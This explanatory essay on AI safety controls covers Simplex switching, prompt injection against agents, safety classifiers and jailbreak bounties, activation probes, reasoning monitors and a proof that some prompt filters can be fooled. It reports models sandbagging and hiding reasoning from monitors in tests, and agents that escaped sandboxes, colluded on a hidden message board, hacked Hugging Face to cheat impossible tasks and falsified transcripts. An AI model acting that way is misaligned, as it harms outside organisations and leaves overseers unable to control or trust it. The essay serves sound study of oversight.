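Halting is safe for a program that edits files, but not for one that is driving a car at speed. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, switches to a backup controller instead of halting. A complex controller, often a learned one, normally drives the car. A monitor tracks the car's state and switches to a simple, verified controller when the state approaches the limit of what the simple controller can handle. The complex controller doesn't need to be verified, because the safety guarantee depends on the simple controller and the switching rule.

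Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, the simple controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the switch takes half a second. If the speed doesn't rise in the meantime, the switch must come at a distance of at least

d = vt + v²/2a = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², stopping takes 80 metres instead of 40, and the switch must come at 90 metres. A monitor that still switches at 50 metres is working as designed, but the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The assumption about speed also matters, because if the learned controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during that half second, the switch must come at about 54 metres even on a dry road.

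The guarantee therefore depends on a physical model, and distribution shift can break it just as it can break a trained refusal. But engineers can list the assumptions here. The formula has only four numbers, and engineers can measure a road's grip. They can also design for a wet road, though the car will then brake earlier than necessary on most days. On ice, where braking might fall to 1 m/s², the switch would have to come at 210 metres.

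*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) distinguishes three sets of states. The safe set contains the states in which nothing bad has happened, the recoverable set contains those from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe, and the trigger set contains those in which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. A monitor that intervenes only at the edge of the safe set always acts too late. For example, a car travelling at full speed 20 metres from an obstacle is still in the safe set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer recoverable.

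Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Engineers calculate in advance which actions keep the system recoverable in each state, and a shield removes the others from the learner's choices. Suppose the car can choose a new action every half second, with no further delay. At 54 metres, keeping its speed leaves 44 metres, more than the 40 it needs to stop. Accelerating at 2 m/s² leaves 43.75 metres, but the car would need 44.1 to stop at the higher speed. The shield therefore removes acceleration and leaves the other choices to the learner.

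A shield can also work during training, so the learner doesn't have to crash to learn that crashing is bad. But a learner that has never experienced the consequences of accelerating may still prefer to accelerate. In that case, safety depends on the weights and the shield together, and someone who copies only the weights doesn't get it.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a Simplex layer for cars and drones that use large general-purpose models. Those models would help interpret the scene and suggest plans, but they wouldn't control the vehicle directly. The monitor would work with an explicit description of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead", which makes the rules easy to state and check. However, a neural network produces this description from camera images, so the description can contain the network's errors, including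 those caused by distribution shift. The paper recommends that components report "unknown" when they are unsure. This helps only when the network's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors.

### When the monitor's measurements are false

So far the monitor has had the correct distance to the obstacle. Now suppose the car has two distance sensors, one of which an attacker may control, and they read 60 metres and 45 metres. The monitor should leave the learned controller in charge if the true distance is 60 metres, but should already have switched away from it if the distance is 45. The readings are the same in both cases, so no computation on them can show which distance is correct. If the car has a third sensor and the attacker still controls at most one, at least two sensors will agree on the correct distance.

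Al-Eryani proves a general version of this for mobile phone networks in which a learned program balances the load between cells, using measurements that come partly from people's phones. Suppose an attacker can corrupt any q measurement channels. A monitor that switches only when the state has left the trigger set can guarantee safety if and only if the state can still be worked out after removing any 2q channels. The threshold is 2q because, when the true state and a false one differ on only 2q channels, the attacker can falsify half of those channels and the monitor can't determine which half is false. In the car, q is 1 and at least one sensor must remain after any two are removed, so three is the smallest number of sensors that works.

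The guarantee assumes noiseless measurements, an immediate switch and a linear network, though real networks are only approximately linear. The negative half of the result is more robust. If the condition fails and the learned program can steer the network into the dangerous state, noise doesn't help the monitor, because the two situations produce the same measurements even without it.

A monitor can still keep the system safe by switching whenever any state that fits the measurements lies outside the trigger set. In Al-Eryani's simulation, a monitor that relied on the attacker's version of the state never switched, and the load rose to 53 times the safe limit. The more cautious monitor switched at step 13 and kept the load below 60% of the limit. But an attacker who pushes the load far enough can force this switch at will. The cautious monitor therefore prevents the danger at the risk of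 losing service, which is a good trade for a car but less so for a ventilator.

The monitor needs only the part of the state that the safety rule concerns, which can let it tolerate more corrupted channels. In a simulated ring of six cells, it could tolerate one corrupted channel when the rule covered every cell, two when it covered a single cell, and three when it covered the total load. Trusted measurements help even more. Adding three counters that phones can't falsify raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six, and the counters' placement mattered as well as their number.

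Another of Al-Eryani's results applies directly to AI agents. A monitor that reads only what agents write, without independent measurements, can't tolerate any corrupted channels. If the database agent writes "this is only the test copy", a check that relies on that sentence gives no protection, so the check has to look up which database the credential opens.

### Permissions and sandboxes for language-model agents

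Nobody has a formula for the states from which a language-model agent can recover. Its controls are mostly reference monitors. In the usual arrangement, according to The Next Web, a policy engine outside the model checks each proposed action against the organisation's rules and the agent's permissions for the task. A log records who acted, on which data and under which rule.

Setting permissions for each task is better than granting one broad set. Suppose the hospital's assistant can read patient records and send email. A doctor asks it to summarise a referral letter and email the summary to Dr Shah, but the letter contains a hidden instruction to send the patient's full record to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model has to read. If the model obeys, an ordinary permission check lets the record go, because the model is allowed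 both to read records and to send email. The Next Web reports that OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software security risks, considers it unclear whether any foolproof way to prevent prompt injection exists.

The hospital can withdraw email permission for tasks that don't need it, but this task does. The hospital therefore needs a more specific rule that lets the assistant send email only to the person the doctor named. To apply this rule, the check must identify which parts of the proposed action came from the doctor and which came from the letter.

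CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data for this purpose. In outline, a design of this kind plans the steps from the doctor's request alone: read the letter, summarise it, and send the summary to Dr Shah. The letter can affect the text of the summary, but it can't add a step or change the recipient, even if the model that reads it follows the hidden line. According to The Next Web, CaMeL's security is provable and holds even when the underlying model stays vulnerable.

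This is also a practical way to handle rules about several runs. A monitor can't determine from a single transcript whether an email reveals a secret. But if the system labels each piece of data with its source, the monitor can check the rule "nothing from the letter may determine the recipient" within one run. This rule is stricter than necessary, since some letters contain a legitimate reply address.

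The design also limits what the system can do. Suppose the doctor instead writes "please arrange whatever this letter asks for", and the letter lists a blood test and a follow-up appointment. Nobody can set the plan before reading the letter, because the letter contains it. The system has to refuse, ask the doctor to approve each step, or follow the steps in the letter, which removes the protection. The Next Web's article supports the logic of the design but not its practical value, because it gives no figures for how many attacks CaMeL stops in tests or how many tasks it can no longer do.

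People who write permission rules have to anticipate each type of harmful action. A sandbox covers a very wide range of accidents with the single rule that nothing inside can affect anything outside. But that rule has to hold without exception, and the OpenAI model that posted its results on GitHub found a gap in its sandbox in an hour.

The agent's work also has to leave the sandbox to be useful. After the agent cleans up a copy of the customer database, the company will want to apply the changes to the live database, and somebody must then decide whether the agent deleted the right records. The sandbox can't make that decision, but it usefully postpones it until a person can compare the two versions.

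### Rules that nobody can write down

Engineers can make a crude rule more useful by making it more precise. The database could let the agent delete the records of customers who have bought nothing in the last seven years, up to 100 an hour, instead of forbidding all deletions. The agent could then do most of the job, and a mistake would be small enough to repair. But each refinement needs more code and more information about the company, which makes the check harder to verify completely. The check also needs updating whenever the company changes its definition of an "old" customer.

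No refinement of the rules can fully capture what the employee wanted. Al-Eryani distinguishes authorisation, which is a fixed fact about who is acting, from correctness, which depends on the situation. An agent with permission to delete old records can delete the wrong ones without breaking any rule.

The gap is widest when the agent gives advice. Suppose a patient asks the hospital's assistant whether to stop taking a blood thinner before a minor operation. Whatever the assistant answers, its only action is to display text, which it has permission to do. The right answer depends on the operation, the drug, the patient's kidneys and the reason for the prescription, and no written rule covers every combination. The hospital can withhold such answers until a clinician approves them, or it can have a classifier judge the text, in which case the control is itself a trained model.

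## Monitors that are themselves learned models

The hospital could train a second program as a monitor, using thousands of answers that clinicians have marked safe or unsafe, to check the assistant's advice on blood thinners without involving a clinician each time. The monitor could judge answers that no written rule covers. But it would also be a neural network, so nobody could prove which answers it would flag, and it would be used on questions unlike those in its training data. A new version of the assistant could also make the monitor less accurate, even if the monitor stayed the same.

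There are three main kinds of learned monitor, which read different things:

- A text classifier reads the conversation, meaning the user's messages, the model's answers or both.
- An activation probe reads activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text.
- A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. This monitor is usually a language model itself.

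Suppose a patient asks about a sedative under a code name. The text classifier has to infer the code name's meaning from the conversation. The probe may detect that the assistant has connected the code name with a drug, and the chain-of-thought monitor may find a sentence where the assistant states the connection. If the assistant answers without writing any reasoning, the chain-of-thought monitor has no input.

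### Classifiers that read the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote examples of both kinds of content, and the researchers varied these through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. They trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's input, and the other rescores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

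The published evidence covers two versions of the monitor. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking one of them, a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field. Nobody submitted one that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site. A monitor that blocked everything would stop every attack, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate.

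The second version was practical enough to deploy. It refused over 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts of kinds it hadn't been trained on, while the model's own safety training stopped only 14%. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. These attacks came from a fixed collection and couldn't adapt to the classifiers, and participants in the reward programme never targeted this version.

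Sharma and colleagues also compared layers of protection on a sample of the human attackers' prompts. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training, 14% with safety training, and 0.5% after they added the prototype's two classifiers. On these prompts, the external control did far more than the training. (The starting rate was low probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers.)

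Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in terms that made sense only alongside the question. The researchers therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. To save money, they then split the work into two stages. A cheap first stage, which is a probe in the final version, checks everything and passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anyone by itself.

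The table counts an attack as high-risk if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Live queries refused | Added computing cost, relative to older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, retested | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
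| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in added compute is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The improvement in security is less certain, because the last row rests on a single successful attack. If the final system were as weak as the older design and attempts were independent, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some rounds. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

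The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the final system scored live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes the refused queries as harmless, but Cunningham and colleagues count all refused queries, some of which may have been harmful.

### Probes that read activations

A probe is much simpler than the model it monitors. For each token, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

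p = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are the learned numbers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues' probe also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

The probe needs almost no extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

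On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human attackers, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. The researchers attribute this to the probe's errors overlapping less with the text classifiers' errors, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data.

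Anthropic also claims that a model's activations are much harder to manipulate than its answers. The recorded exchanges can't establish this, because the attackers in them weren't trying to fool a probe. The live attacks on the final system are better evidence, because an attack that kept the probe's score low would never have reached the second stage, and only one high-risk attack succeeded.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a new version of the model needs a new probe, or at least a recheck of the old one. The probe also needs access to the activations, which a hospital that rents its model over the internet usually won't have.

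### When almost every alarm is false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests but also flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags about 50,000 harmless requests, so only about 1 alarm in 500 is real.

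Catching the last harmful request would hardly change that ratio. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would help much more, but it would still leave about 5,000 false alarms, or 50 for every real one.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each alarm. If the system only withholds the answer, it unnecessarily refuses 50,000 of 10 million requests, which many companies could accept. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each alarm, finding the 99 harmful requests takes more than 4,000 hours. Automatically closing the account after each alarm would be indefensible because almost all the alarms are false.

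A second monitor can reduce the number of false alarms if only the alarms that both monitors raise are kept. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 98 real alarms and 250 false ones remain. All 50,000 false alarms remain if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a monitor that grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 4 means that an action seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor has assigned this level only by mistake or in artificial tests, so OpenAI has no real cases from which to estimate how many it would miss. The false alarms don't show that the monitor is bad, since even a good one would produce mostly false alarms for such a rare event.

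### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Actions alone often don't reveal whether a model made an honest mistake. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge may lack the knowledge or may be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Its written reasoning can show which is happening, if the model writes down what determines its answer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test this, OpenAI had each model perform tasks and asked a second model, the monitor, questions about what the first had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. The monitor received the reasoning, the actions or both. Monitors that read the reasoning, alone or with the actions, generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

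Monitors that read only the actions did better on Astra, but part of that improvement isn't reassuring. In one task, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less well.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Sometimes Astra wrote almost nothing. It also needs written reasoning less than earlier models did. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra can solve 30.9-minute mathematics problems half the time, compared with 3.6-minute problems for Sol. The institute warns that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems.

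Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI gave models problems along with an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.

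In other tests, OpenAI told the models to misbehave and avoid detection. When the models sandbagged by deliberately giving wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's cases but nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which also receives the actions, caught almost no cases from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

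Monitors did better when the misbehaviour involved visible actions or required long reasoning. In one test, researchers told Astra to attack a planted server and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and none in some successful attacks, but a monitor that also read its actions caught every attack. In another test, Astra had to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while writing software. A monitor with full access always detected this, so OpenAI doesn't think Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

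OpenAI emphasises that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol. It regards the model's own alignment as the primary protection and monitoring as an additional layer. Some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned comes from a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, in which OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. But a monitor that misses more misbehaviour also produces fewer flags, and the same report finds that monitors generally work less well on Astra. Missed cases may not explain much of the difference, because serious misbehaviour often involves conspicuous actions, but the counts alone can't establish that Astra is better aligned.

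Nobody has fully explained the decline. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and quite confident that Astra's architecture isn't behind the greater control. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several outside experts worry more about the precedent. They fear that other companies will extend Astra's looped design, which repeats some of its internal computation, until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

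### Detecting when a classifier meets unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can also get worse because its users have changed. Its operators may not notice, since they don't receive the correct verdict on each message as it arrives. In a June preprint, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested whether the classifier's own scores could provide a warning.

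The method compares recent scores, for example the latest 100, with a set collected earlier. For every possible score, it calculates the fraction of each set at or below that score, and raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two fractions exceeds a threshold. If 95% of the earlier scores were at most 0.2 and only 60% of the recent ones are, the largest difference is at least 0.35.

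Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of change, in 800 runs. The method detected the change in 86.8% of runs without raising an alarm on a matching stream that hadn't changed. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came on average about 40 messages after the change. But the messages went from harmless to mostly harmful, a much bigger change than most deployed classifiers will face. The experiment measured changes in the scores, not in the classifier's accuracy.

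In the example with 1 harmful request in 100,000, a tenfold increase in harmful requests would still leave about 99% of 100-message windows without one. The scores will also look normal if attackers find messages that the classifier scores as harmless. The method also raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed traffic like a real service's, unless someone recalibrated it on representative messages. It's therefore better suited to detecting a sudden change in the users than a few successful attackers.

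Leong also found a simpler fault in monitors that reason before giving a score. To save money, an operator may limit how many tokens the monitor can use. If the reasoning uses them all, the monitor returns nothing, and the surrounding software may record a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three reasoning models from OpenAI and Google returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. One of them, OpenAI's o3, gave valid scores half the time at 46 tokens for harmless messages, but needed 117 to do so for harmful messages with attack text attached. A limit that works in tests on ordinary messages could therefore fail on harmful ones. Operators can avoid this by treating an empty response as an error instead of a safe score.

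### Ball and colleagues' proof that some filters must fail

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that filters have a limit that better engineering can't remove, and concludes that safety can't come from filters outside a model's architecture and weights. Its main theorem concerns filters that read the prompt, and it uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve but only after a set amount of work.

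The puzzle's creator multiplies two prime numbers to get n and chooses a starting number r. The solver has to square r a fixed number of times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using more computers doesn't help. With primes 7 and 11, n is 77. Starting from r = 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

The creator can take a shortcut because they know the primes, 7 and 11. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Dividing this exponent by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the creator can compute 2⁴ instead and get the answer, 16. In a real puzzle, the primes are so large that nobody else can feasibly work them out from n.

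The theorem then combines the puzzle with a specially constructed model:

1. The attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. The attacker generates an innocent-looking prompt with a simple language model. Such a model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely words, and the attacker supplies the digits instead. The resulting text looks like any other text from that model.
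3. The constructed model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem requires the filter to accept harmless prompts, which excludes the trivial solution of blocking everything. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, which is a standard but unproven assumption.

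Ball and colleagues defend the condition that the filter must be much faster than the model by arguing that anyone with an equally powerful filter could use it instead of the model, and would also have to make it safe. But a filter and an assistant do different jobs. A large model trained to recognise dangerous medical advice might be poor at treating patients, and a hospital might accept a slow check for a few risky requests. Two further theorems cover slower filters, but in those the constructed model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker uses. Another covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, provided that certain hidden marks in text can survive the rewriting.

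A separate theorem on output filtering shows that for any model, there is another with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In this theorem, an imaginary judge decides which outputs are harmful by solving puzzles hidden in them, and neither the filter nor the model can consult the judge. Ball and colleagues interpret the judge as the environment, which may reveal harm only after somebody acts on the output. They also point out that filtering outputs is easy when harm is easy to recognise. So the theorem shows that some harm may be impossible to recognise in advance, which would be as much a problem for a safety-trained model as for a filter.

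These theorems all show that models exist for which filters fail, but not that training produces such models. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models are contrived, but reply that attacks which once looked artificial have caused real damage, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. That is a good reason not to dismiss the theorems, but it leaves open how likely such a model is. An ordinary language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it would probably have to do the long series of squarings in its written reasoning or with a tool, where a monitor could see them.

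The theorems also don't cover filters with access to the model's internals. The constructed model has to decrypt the request before it can obey it, and a probe might detect the request at that point, although someone who builds a model for this purpose might try to hide the decrypted request too. The theorems don't cover limits on what a model can do either, such as a read-only credential. The main theorem rules out a guarantee that relies only on a fast prompt filter and has to hold for every model, so it doesn't support the broader conclusion that safety can't come from outside the model.

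### What a separate monitor still adds

A learned monitor can be useful even if it can't guarantee safety. One reason is that it can fail on different inputs than the model does, so an attacker has to fool both at once. A separate monitor may lack this advantage, since two classifiers trained on the same data may share many errors.

A learned monitor can use information that the monitored model never receives or that an attacker can't easily change, such as an account's history or a tool's own records. In OpenAI's tests of sabotage in a copy of its own systems, Astra often evaded monitors that read only its reasoning, but almost never evaded a specialised monitor that also read its actions. The production monitor did less well, sometimes failing to give Astra's sabotage the top priority rating, which immediately alerts the security team.

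Finally, a developer can change the monitor without changing the guarded model's weights, because the two are separate programs. Sharma and colleagues adapted their approach to chemical weapons by writing a new constitution and training new classifiers. If the hospital discovers a new way to get sedative doses out of its assistant, it can lower the classifier's threshold for blocking an answer that same afternoon, without fine-tuning and retesting the assistant. It would then have to accept more false alarms until it has trained a better classifier.

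## How far the argument justifies external control

Even if opacity, adaptivity and distribution shift rule out a guarantee in the weights, it doesn't follow that external control can provide one. People may have to accept weaker evidence, or decide not to use the model for the intended purpose. Ball and colleagues' argument has the same gap, because they infer from the limits of filters that safety must come from inside the model.

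External control does provide a guarantee against some harms. For example, a model using a credential without delete permission can't delete records if the database enforces that permission. No comparable control exists for bad advice about blood thinners. In practice, the dispute is about how much of the danger a written rule can block.

### The case for a runtime contract

Ng and colleagues make the most developed case for external control. Their runtime contract blocks dangerous actions and requires hard evidence that a task is finished, meaning evidence that a program can check without trusting anything the model wrote. If a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug, the software around it reruns the developer's tests and accepts the fix only if they pass. Every event goes into a log whose entries are chained together, so altering one later breaks the chain. Ng and colleagues also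 argue that people can see when a written rule fails and fix it within hours, whereas a fault in a trained tendency can grow unnoticed.

They collected 52 publicly reported incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and judged whether a layered set of controls could have prevented each one. They rated 40 as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. They classified only one, which involved Meta's game-playing program CICERO, as mainly a problem with the model's goals.

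These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because Ng and colleagues coded each incident by comparing what happened with what a working control would have done. They didn't ask whether a better-trained model would also have avoided the incident. Either a working control or better training would plausibly have stopped Replit's agent from deleting a database during a freeze. The survey also lacks cases where training prevented an agent from doing damage, because nobody reports them. Ng and colleagues treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused each incident.

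Their audit of 12 agent systems is more persuasive because it uses public documentation to examine what existing systems do. Eleven of them keep the outputs of the agent's tools, and nine keep a record of changed files. But only two require something like hard evidence before they accept a task: GitHub's Copilot agent, which relies on the developer's own tests, and a research benchmark called OSWorld. Most of the others already collect useful evidence but leave users to check it, which looks like an easy problem to fix.

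Ng and colleagues also reviewed 32 cases in which an AI system wrongly presented its work as correct or complete, and identified the minimum evidence that would have exposed each one. That evidence was a citation lookup in eight cases and a test run in seven. They point out that a check at the end comes too late if the agent has already deleted something, so destructive actions need a permission check or human approval beforehand. They would also send a person any consequential actions that no program can check, which limits how much of the contract can run automatically.

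### The case that the model has to stay within its limits

A useful agent needs some permissions, and a capable one may find a harmful way to use them or a gap in the rules around them. How often this leads to harm depends on how often the model oversteps and how often the controls fail to stop it. Suppose the controls fail in 1 of every 100 attempts. A model that makes 10,000 attempts a year gets through about 100 times a year, while a model that makes ten gets through about once in ten years. To bring the first model down to the second's rate by improving the controls alone, engineers would have to cut the controls' failure rate by a factor of a thousand.

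The failure rate may not stay at 1% either. A persistent model can use each blocked attempt to plan the next, and models are getting better at finding security flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face as agents become more capable.

Ng and colleagues reply that a system capable enough to ignore external limits could also deceive the people who evaluate its alignment. This is a good reason not to rely on alignment alone, but it doesn't show that external limits would hold. Each side convincingly explains how the other's safeguard can fail, which is the main reason to use both. Using both helps less if they tend to fail together.

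### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two layers, such as a model's training and a monitor, each fail in 1% of dangerous situations. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

If training and the monitor each fail in 1% of situations and their failures are independent, both fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 of situations, or 1 in 10,000. If the monitor fails in 30% of the situations in which training has failed, both fail together in 0.01 × 0.30, or 30 in 10,000. The monitor can still have an overall failure rate of 1% in the second case, so a developer who tested each layer separately would get the same two failure rates for both systems, although one system fails 30 times as often.

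The difference grows when many agents run at once. If 1,200 agents each meet one dangerous situation, the chance that at least one gets past both layers is 11% with independent failures and 97% with the correlated ones. Both figures assume that the agents act separately. If they share what they learn, an agent that gets past both layers can help the others do the same.

Failures tend to coincide when a situation is new to both layers, or when the model hides its misbehaviour from the monitor. Developers therefore need to measure the second layer on the cases that got past the first. OpenAI published a monitoring framework on 29 October that makes some of this possible, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Cheap probes screen a model's activity first, and a reviewer model examines what they flag, along with a random 5% of what they pass. If the reviewer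 found two serious cases in that 5%, the probes would probably have missed about 40 in total. The estimate would still leave out everything that the reviewer missed too. (Frontier reinforcement learning runs and OpenAI's internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.)

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Its agents broke out of their isolated environments and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and later into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of this activity came from an internal research model that ran with fewer safeguards than the company's released products.

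Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had reinforced similar cheating, which may have contributed to the behavior.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents joined in even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks. The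 attack's purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The agents could already produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

Containment also failed. OpenAI had given the agents access to a shared server so that they could install software, and they used it to reach both one another and the internet. A single weak point defeated two kinds of isolation, so a calculation that treated them as independent would have underestimated the chance of both failing.

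An internal team had already seen agents use the message board and reach the internet in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in late June didn't stop the evaluation. After the server broke down on 4 July, the security team rebuilt it without knowing how significant the message board was. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. This counts against Ng and colleagues' claim that failures of written rules are visible and quick to fix, because some people could see the violation for weeks, but those who could have stopped it didn't understand it.

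Neither training nor monitoring ended the attack on Hugging Face. It died down after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped then. OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A security alert on 19 July led the company to start shutting down the remaining runs.

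The investigation also exposed a problem with controls that rely on logs. Agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Chaining log entries makes later edits detectable, but it doesn't reveal that an entry was false when it was written. The software that records an agent's actions therefore has to run where the agent can't tamper with it.

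Either a sandbox with no route to the internet or agents that gave up on impossible tasks would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Supporters of either approach can therefore cite the incident, but it is weaker evidence about released products because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and never intended to release the main model.

### Two later disclosures

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that two Claude models and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The earliest evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Containment clearly failed, but the models' conduct is harder to judge, because testers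 in a cybersecurity evaluation ask a model to attack something, and a model may have had little reason to think that its target was real.

OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got through a gap in the company's internet filtering and queried a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run and paused training on its most capable models. The model had again overstepped and the containment had again been incomplete, but this time the monitor worked, and people could step in within minutes instead of weeks.

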